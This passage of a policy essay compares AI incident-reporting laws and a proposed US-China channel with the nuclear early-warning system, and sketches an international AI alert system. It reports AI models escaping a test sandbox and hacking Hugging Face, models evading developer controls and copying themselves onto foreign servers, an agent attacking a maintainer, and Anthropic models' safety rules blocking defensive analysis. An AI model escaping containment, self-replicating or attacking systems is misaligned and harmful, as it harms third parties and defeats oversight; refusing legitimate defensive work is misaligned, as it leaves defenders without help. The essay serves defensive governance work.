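The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused to sign, but the duty in Article 55 still applies to it.

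If OpenAI had judged the Medicare intrusion to be a serious cybersecurity breach, the code would have required it to report within five days to the AI Office in Brussels, although the affected government was Australia's.

California's law has a narrower trigger. A critical safety incident includes the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if it causes death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare incident probably meets none of these conditions. California's choice of recipient is sensible, though, because the Office of Emergency Services already runs a warning centre staffed day and night, and the state could take urgent AI reports there without hiring a new night shift. The law leaves the office to decide how developers submit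 reports.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could also face federal challenges. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. The order does not itself repeal any state law. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred. A company with a slow internal review could take weeks to make that determination and still report on time.

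China's deadlines are the shortest by far. A company that runs critical infrastructure must report a relatively serious cyber incident to its sector regulator and the police within an hour. If the incident is more serious, the regulator must inform the national authorities within another half hour. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which then has an hour to pass on a major case. National officials should know of a major incident within an hour and a half if it affects critical infrastructure, and within five hours in most other cases.

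These rules are not specific to AI. They would cover an AI agent that shut down a payment system or exposed the personal data of millions of people, but not a laboratory test in which a model tried to escape its controls. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI safety among the risks that officials must watch for, but it does not set a deadline in hours for AI developers.

Outside China, the deadlines are far too long for an alert. Europe's shortest is 48 hours and some laws allow 15 days, while the nuclear manual sets a four-hour limit for telling every government. In 2003, the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. These laws are mainly meant to let a regulator investigate the cause and order the company to change its product, which it can still do if it reads the report after two weeks.

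### Whether one government has to warn another

Under all of these duties, warnings go from a company to a domestic authority or, in the EU's case, to one in Brussels. Only the EU has rules for passing a warning further. Under article 73, a national authority must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, following product safety rules that already include a rapid alert system connecting the member states.

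NIS2, a separate EU law on cyber security, is closer to what an AI alert would need because it obliges one government to warn another. Hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. If the incident concerns two or more member states, the authorities must inform the other affected states without undue delay. This duty would apply to an attack by an AI agent as much as to one by a human hacker. But it operates among countries that already share laws and a court, and it gives a government outside the EU no right to a warning.

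California has no such duty. Its officials may pass reports of critical safety incidents to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require federal officials to inform anyone abroad. Under China's measures, reports likewise go no further than the national authorities.

Suppose a US company discovers that one of its models has broken into hospital computers in several countries. If nobody's life is in immediate danger, the company could take 15 days to tell California, which could take another day to tell the federal government. A federal official might then look up the affected countries in the UN directory. Even if everyone acted in good faith, the hospitals could wait more than two weeks. The company would probably call them itself, and may have good reasons to do so quickly, such as the risk of lawsuits. But a call from a company the hospital has never dealt with could easily look like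 fraud.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important attempt to create a duty between governments involves the United States and China, which build the most capable models. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with China's Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel later that week.

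The US and China announced the channel in nearly the same words. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), refers to "AI-related incidents". Both sides also agreed to hold regular talks about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

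The difference in names is harmless as long as both sides mean the same systems. It matters more that neither announcement defined an incident. Berkowitz noted that neither made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent narrowed the scope a little in a speech on 10 November, six weeks after the summit. He said the two countries expected to establish a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

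Bessent's wording resembles the Early Notification Convention, which also puts the duty on the state responsible for the source of the danger. Responsibility is easier to assign for a reactor because reactors stay in one place. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. If criminals in a third country used one of them to attack US hospitals, officials in Beijing might reasonably say that they knew nothing about the attack, or that the model was no longer theirs.

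A week after the speech, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what a government should do after receiving an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This risk is the strongest reason to have the channel. If a US model escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, it would look to Beijing much like a deliberate American operation. A call in the first hour could prevent retaliation, but only if the Chinese official believed it, and a government that had launched the attack deliberately would also have good reason to make that call.

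Earlier contacts could make such a call more credible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow even these. A monthly test message would be even simpler and would show that someone answers, though it would not build much trust.

The choice of officials may also matter. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI talks took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators know each other well after eight rounds of talks, but they do not normally work at night, few are experts on AI, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt their contact just when the AI channel was needed. The two militaries are working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication, and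 a military duty desk would be staffed at night. But a call from the Pentagon about a failed software test might cause the alarm that the channel is supposed to prevent.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

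Even a working channel would serve only two countries, and it would not have helped Australia in June. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism could be a precedent for other countries. That is possible, but twenty governments with direct lines to one another would need 190 lines, compared with 20 if they all connected to a central office like the IEC.

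### The Manchester Compact and the network of institutes

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain wants to bring more countries into the proposed Manchester Compact, an agreement on AI, when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the compact's central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The compact would also cover incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

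"Incident reporting" in the compact could mean that companies report to their own governments, which would mostly spread rules like those in California and the EU to more countries. It could also mean that governments report to each other, which would be the start of an international alert system. Britain has not yet published terms that settle this, and the compact has no contact points, deadlines or drills.

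Burnham gave an example of why the second meaning matters. He told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Some other governments may run similar pension software. They would benefit from hearing within hours how the attackers got in, while they could still close the same gap.

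The G20 includes the United States, China, the European Union and the African Union, so an agreement there would reach nearly all the countries with leading AI companies. G20 agreements are usually political commitments with no legal force. Such an agreement could still work, since the IAEA's operations manual is not binding either, but the manual is supported by two treaties and a permanent staff.

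The International Network of AI Safety Institutes includes experts who could help run an alert system. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched it in November 2024. Its members run joint tests of AI models and compare methods, and in late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has not announced a duty to report incidents, a desk staffed at night or an alert drill, and China is not a member.

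Personal contacts between the institutes are still useful. If US officials had learned of the Medicare intrusion, someone at the American institute could have called a colleague at the Australian one who would immediately understand the technical details. The institutes would be well suited to interpreting a report, as long as another office, open at night, took the first call.

### Compared with the nuclear arrangement

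The table describes each arrangement as of early December 2026. "None announced" means that the governments concerned have not publicly set up that part, though they may have private arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who warns whom | Named contacts | All-hours cover | Time limits | Drills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert system | State to close neighbours and the IEC; IEC to all states | Yes | Required, but many contacts miss tests | 1 hour to close neighbours, 2 to the IEC, 4 to all states | ConvEx-1, 2 and 3 |
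| UN cyber directory | Any state to any other, voluntarily | Yes, from more than 120 states | Not assured | None for warnings | Pings; a simulation planned for 2025 |
| EU AI Act and code | Company to regulator; national authority to Commission | Regulators | None announced | 2 to 15 days for companies | None announced |
| California, SB 53 | Company to state | Office of Emergency Services | The office has a 24-hour warning centre | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | None announced |
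| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Company to state | State oversight office | None announced | 72 hours | None announced |
| China's cyber reporting rules | Company to regulator; regulator to national authorities | Regulators and police | Implied by the one-hour deadline | 1 to 4 hours for companies | None announced for AI |
| US-China channel | Each government to the other | None announced | None announced | "Promptly", according to Bessent | None announced |
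| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Undecided | None | None | None | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No duty to warn | Institutes, but no alert contacts announced | None announced | None | Joint model tests, but no alert drills |

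## How each part could be copied for AI alerts

An escape in July 2026 illustrates what an AI alert system would have to handle. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when several of them broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Hugging Face stopped it and, on 16 July, announced it without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. Both companies are based in the United States, but a similar escape could easily reach servers abroad.

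### The trigger

A state has to report a nuclear accident when a release across a border is likely, even if no one has been harmed yet, but most AI laws require a report only after harm occurs. California's law also excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, so the company did not have to report the break-in. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in New York and Illinois.

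Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to write a better trigger. It has eight criteria, which an official works through in order, beginning with whether AI caused the event at all. Three kinds of event then go straight to international escalation, even if they have not yet harmed anyone:

- a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
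- a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leave the developer's control;
- the developer loses control of the model itself.

The World Health Organization treats smallpox the same way, requiring a country to report a single case. Most other events escalate only if the harm is severe and several countries must cooperate to contain it. A near miss that exposes a fault in other systems triggers a weaker "alert".

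When Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. A cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude led to immediate escalation. The case of an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work led only to an alert. Ten cases is a small sample, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

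The IAEA manual has a separate procedure for raised radiation of unknown origin, and an AI manual would need one for events in which AI involvement is only suspected. An alleged ricin plot in India ended in "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and a night desk will often lack that confirmation. Even when AI involvement is clear, its source may not be. Hugging Face could see that an autonomous agent was attacking it, but not who was running the agent.

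One of the five escalated cases probably does not belong in an emergency channel. By OpenAI's figures, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This is serious, but it has no specific start time, and a duty officer could do nothing about it immediately. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harms against an agreed baseline and reporting abnormal changes.

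Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a different trigger. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a document arguing from test results that the model does not pose certain grave dangers. Any event that weakens a claim in the document would count as an incident. If the developer has claimed that the model cannot help a novice attack a power grid, and then catches it doing so, the staff would have little doubt that this is an incident. But the rule gives companies a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and would have the government review the documents to counter it. The rule also covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the July escape.

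A short list of observable facts would probably work best as the trigger for an emergency alert, much as conditions inside a nuclear plant determine its emergency class. An engineer working at night can often tell that a model is running on computers its developer does not control, but would need much longer to work out whether it might cause a billion dollars of damage, one of the thresholds in California's law.

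Lesser events would suit a voluntary category like the nuclear advisory message. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. A warning can therefore help other developers find similar faults even when the original incident is over.

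### From the company to its government

A document from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority after the event, and incident response, which is the work of containing it. An alert has to reach the authority while the incident can still be contained.

Ortega proposed that developers be legally required to tell a government agency about an incident at once, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. The developer and the agency would both name contacts. The agency would monitor a phone line or mailbox at all hours, and developers would use a short form to report what happened, what effects it had and what they had done about it. Ortega modelled this on existing US practice, such as the requirement that nuclear plants notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on the severity. California and New York have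 since made reporting a legal duty, but they usually allow companies much more time.

A day is reasonable for a written account but too long for a first warning. An AI rule could copy the nuclear treaty's two steps by requiring a phone call within an hour and the form within 24 hours. The EU's code of practice makes an early call easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026).

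But a company can report only what it has noticed, and in July the victim noticed first. The desk should also take calls from victims and from cloud companies, which rent out servers. It may need a route for employees whose managers want to keep quiet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists whether reporters are anonymous as one of seven basic design choices for a reporting system.

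It is also unclear when the US government learned about the July escape. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but that statement gives no date. A single emergency number with a call log would settle such questions.

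A proposal from June 2024 would start the process earlier, when someone discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. Cyber security researchers already practise coordinated disclosure, telling a software maker about a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before criminals hear of it. Under the proposal, a US government coordinator would receive similar reports about AI models and pass them to the agencies that could prepare a defence. If a model were good at attacking power grids, for example, grid operators could start fixing weaknesses before its release.

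At the time, a 2023 executive order required US developers to report some test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Small Wars Journal, his June 2026 order created a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release and put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse resembles the proposed coordinator, but finding and fixing software flaws is a narrower job than tracking every dangerous ability of a model.

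### Who answers and who speaks

The Global Biz Outlook opinion piece *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* recommends that governments appoint a national AI emergency contact point that works around the clock. Most would not need a new desk, because a cyber security centre or civil defence office that already has night staff could take the call and wake the right person.

Choosing that person would be harder for an AI alert than for a nuclear one, because a radiation regulator can speak about most nuclear emergencies. An escaped model is a matter for the cyber agency, while a model that helped design a virus is a matter for the health ministry. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance. Foreign callers would still benefit from one office that gives the government's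 answer, even if that office has to get the answer from another ministry.

The recipient also needs the power to act. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities, such as containing a model that is already in use, against a range of crisis scenarios. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 at once, and the ratings suggest that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. These are pilot results, with at most two ratings for each capability. But a single gap could spoil a response. For example, a government might receive an accurate alert about a model on a server in its territory but have no legal power to make the hosting company disconnect it.

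### The central office and its platform

An AI office could start by authenticating, verifying and relaying reports, as the IEC does. It would not have to predict what an escaped model will do next, which even the developer may know little about.

Much of the published work on AI emergencies leaves out this international step. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches kinds of incident to responses. It says an incident involving many copies of a model would almost certainly cross borders, but does not cover coordination between countries. The Future Society, a nonprofit, calls for common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing and early warning. Covino and colleagues recommend a common standard for security alerts about AI agents.

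None of this yet amounts to a form that an officer could fill in at night. Based on the nuclear forms, a first version might ask for:

- the model and version, and the most dangerous things it could do in tests;
- where it is running, with the accounts and network addresses it uses;
- how others can recognise its activity;
- what recipients should do first, such as suspending an account and saving its records;
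- a phone number for questions.

The accounts and addresses would help foreign specialists work out where the danger may appear next, as the weather forecast does in a nuclear report.

An AI platform would need one more level of sharing than USIE, for developers and cloud companies, which can often act faster than a ministry. Companies have some channels of their own. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, NVIDIA says it would warn other developers of severe hazards through its security bulletin, but attackers can read a public bulletin too.

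The platform would be a more attractive target than USIE. A model that can find unknown flaws in commercial software might find one in the alert website, then read the responders' plans or send false reports. States would therefore need a backup on a separate network. An incoming phone call would not be enough to confirm a message, because AI can imitate a familiar voice. The officer should hang up and call back on the number in the official list.

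### A model on foreign servers

Suppose a developer in California finds at 3:00 on a winter morning that its unreleased model is running without permission on rented servers in Ireland and Singapore. It is 11:00 in Dublin and 19:00 in Singapore, where many offices have closed. In the table, the developer calls the US government within half an hour, and everyone then takes as long as the nuclear limits allow. No country has adopted these limits for AI.

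| Time since discovery | Time in California | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 03:00 | The developer finds the copies |
| 0:30 | 03:30 | The developer has called the US warning point |
| 1:30 | 04:30 | The United States has warned Ireland and Singapore directly |
| 2:30 | 05:30 | The US report has reached the central office |
| 3:00 | 06:00 | The central office has checked the content |
| 4:30 | 07:30 | The central office has told all states |

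The US warning point wakes an official who is authorized to speak for the government, and that official calls the warning points in Ireland and Singapore. Those warning points ask the two hosting companies to disconnect the servers but preserve the data, which investigators will need to find out whether the model has copied itself elsewhere. The central office then tells the other governments which accounts and addresses to look for.

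If the developer took the full 24 hours allowed in Ortega's proposal, Ireland and Singapore would hear after 25 hours and the last governments after 28.

Even four hours is a long time for software. The models that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, according to Forlini. If the actions were spread evenly over four days, the models took more than 700 every four hours, although most of the actions failed. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026).

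A large AI model spreads less easily than a worm because it needs powerful chips, but copying it is quick. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If every copy immediately made another at that speed, the number could double 18 times in four hours, to more than 260,000. A shortage of suitable servers would stop the doubling far earlier, but even a few extra copies would make the search much harder.

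The developer should therefore call the hosting companies first, without waiting for any government, because the companies may be able to disconnect the servers within minutes. This call would be like a nuclear plant warning the town across the border. The official calls are still necessary, because a hosting company may doubt a stranger on the phone and governments need to know about the danger in case the model has moved elsewhere. For Ireland and Singapore, a sensible target might be 15 minutes from the time the US government learns of the escape. For countries where nobody has seen a copy, four hours would be acceptable, though an hour would be better.

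Shorter limits would have made little difference in July, when OpenAI took about nine days to discover the escape. Allowing four more hours for an alert brings the total to about 220 hours, and halving the time for the alert would cut that total by less than 1 per cent. Better monitoring inside the company would have saved far more time.

The first list of affected places is also likely to be incomplete. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. The company was still notifying the owners of affected services. An AI alert would need frequent updates for the same reason as a nuclear one. A government that found nothing in its first search may have to search again for a different account.

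### Drills

All three levels of ConvEx have an AI equivalent, but companies would have to take part at every level. A test message between governments would not show whether a developer's night staff had a number for their own government. A better basic drill would start with a call to the developer and end when a hosting company abroad confirmed that it had found a dummy account.

The harder exercises could draw on two proposals. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that companies share their scenarios of how things could go wrong, so that governments can use them in tabletop exercises. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes adapting CRITIC, a US message system from 1959 that carries urgent warnings to top officials including the president, and holding drills based on it.

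The July escape would make a good script because its dates are public. The organisers could first tell the players only what Hugging Face knew, which was that an unidentified AI agent was inside its systems, and give them OpenAI's information later. The players would then have to decide whether to warn anyone before they knew whose model it was.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that an AI incident may be easier to hide than a nuclear one. Radiation monitors abroad eventually detect a large nuclear release, so a government that says nothing risks being found out. A model running on rented servers may leave no comparable trace. Victims can detect attacks, as Hugging Face did, but only OpenAI's own investigation connected that attack to its tests. Covino and colleagues suggest giving verifiable identifiers to AI agents that interact with critical infrastructure, and setting up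 an exchange through which large model and cloud companies would detect and disrupt hostile agents. Both would help, although an escaped model might discard its identifier. An AI alert system would probably depend more than the nuclear one on the willingness of governments and companies to report, which drills can't test.

AI companies also have most of the information. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger early, and have the least incentive to report it. Nuclear operators also know more than their governments, but nuclear regulators have inspectors and legal powers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US regulator stationed at least two of its staff at every nuclear plant, as Ortega describes. For AI, a legal duty to report is a start, but governments also need a way to check that companies comply.

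A third problem is that countries have not agreed on a threshold for reporting. China's guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, according to Zhang and colleagues, while the EU's code sets its deadlines by the type of harm. But the nuclear treaty has no numerical threshold either, and in the 2013 exercise Morocco's reports went out despite the disagreement over whether the treaty applied. Governments could agree on a few clear triggers for AI alerts and allow voluntary reports of everything else.

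A warning can leave out details that could help attackers. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, did not name the software that its models had exploited to get online. OpenAI named the product a week later, and the maker confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. In the meantime, other users of the product did not know that they were at risk. A confidential alert could have told the most exposed organisations to disconnect the product without explaining how the attack worked.

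Rival governments may not trust whoever relays the message. China would have reason to doubt an office run by US allies, and Washington would be equally wary of one in Beijing. But an AI alert can be easier to check than a report about a reactor. If it lists an account on a server in Shanghai, Chinese specialists can check that account themselves. Contact between emergencies would also help, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argued in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, the two governments plan to exchange good practices for testing advanced models, which would give their officials a reason to speak regularly.

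False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 20 developers each run 500 risky tests a year, and their monitoring wrongly reports an escape in one test out of 500. If there are also two real escapes that year, 20 of the 22 alarms will be false. Whether this matters depends on what people are expected to do when they receive an alert. Checking an account takes minutes, but disconnecting a hospital's computers can delay treatment, so requests for more drastic action should need stronger evidence. A lack of timely advice can also cause unnecessary shutdowns. According to Chatham House, some British hospital trusts switched off their systems as a precaution during WannaCry because central advice had not reached them early enough.

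Finally, no international body has a reserve of AI responders like the IAEA's 200. The national AI safety institutes employ people who test models, and Chatham House suggests forming rapid-response teams from them. Private organisations could also provide responders. After the July escape, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. An alert office could arrange such help in advance, but it would have to exclude experts who work for the company under investigation.

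Responders would also need suitable tools. Forlini reported that when Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack, the models' safety rules blocked much of the work. Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted cyber defenders. Emergency teams should have that kind of access before an incident.

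### Possible hosts

Crises tend to strengthen existing institutions rather than create new ones, according to Chatham House. It considers the network of AI safety institutes the most promising host for response teams, and suggests that the UN's digital technology office could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI.

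The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the July escape, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has an AI-written summary and a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. Such an entry is useful for research but falls far short of an official alert.

The drawbacks in the table are mostly inferences from each body's membership and present work.

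| Possible host | What it could contribute | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| UN cyber directory | Official contacts in more than 120 states, and experience with test messages | Does not check or relay alerts |
| UN digital technology office | A mandate that includes AI, and access to all UN members | No known night desk or technical reserve |
| Network of AI safety institutes | People who understand the models and have links to developers | China is not a member |
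| Financial Stability Board | Practised crisis contacts, with both the United States and China as members | Covers only finance |
| OECD | Experience in defining and recording AI incidents | China is not a member; the monitor is not an emergency service |
| IAEA | A working model of the whole system | Its mandate is nuclear, and its budget is already under strain |

No candidate has everything needed, so it makes more sense to divide the work than to choose one. The UN directory could hold the contact list, an existing emergency centre could answer calls at night, and the safety institutes could interpret the reports. China would need a technical partner outside the network, or its own experts in a joint team. Smaller countries should also have a say in the rules. Chatham House notes that many countries hurt by the 2008 financial crisis had little influence over the regulations that followed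 it.

### Starting with a contact list and surprise tests

Governments could set up the simplest parts without a treaty. Each government would name an office that answers at all hours and another that is authorized to speak for the state. Each leading developer and cloud company would name a night contact. The host would then test all these contacts at unexpected times. The UN cyber directory already has a list and a test procedure, so governments could begin by adding AI specialists to it.

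This would be cheap, especially if the night desk shares officers with an existing centre. Mengesha and colleagues describe assigning lead bodies and auditing contact networks as relatively budget-neutral steps that governments can take before a crisis. Chatham House argues that treaties should also be drafted before a crisis creates the will to sign them. A tested contact list would give the negotiators a working arrangement to build on.

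The tests should follow the whole route that a real alert would take. In the example with Ireland and Singapore, the alert has to pass through four offices: the developer's, the US government's, the foreign government's and the hosting company's. If each office independently answers in time 80 per cent of the time, the alert gets through without delay only 41 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, the figure rises to 81 per cent. Officials who tested only their own office would greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

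The organisers should publish the average response times from the first year and give each office its own result privately. The tests should be unannounced, because a developer that knows the date can have its best people awake and ready. To prevent confusion with a real escape, every test message could begin by stating clearly that it is a test and ask the recipient only to pass it on.

A contact list would not oblige anyone to report. A government or company could answer every test within minutes and still conceal a real escape, and politicians might cite the good test results as a reason not to pass stronger laws. But the list would immediately help people who want to give a warning and do not know whom to call. The participants could start with the countries that have the most AI developers and large data centres, since an escaped model needs powerful chips and would probably look for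 them there.
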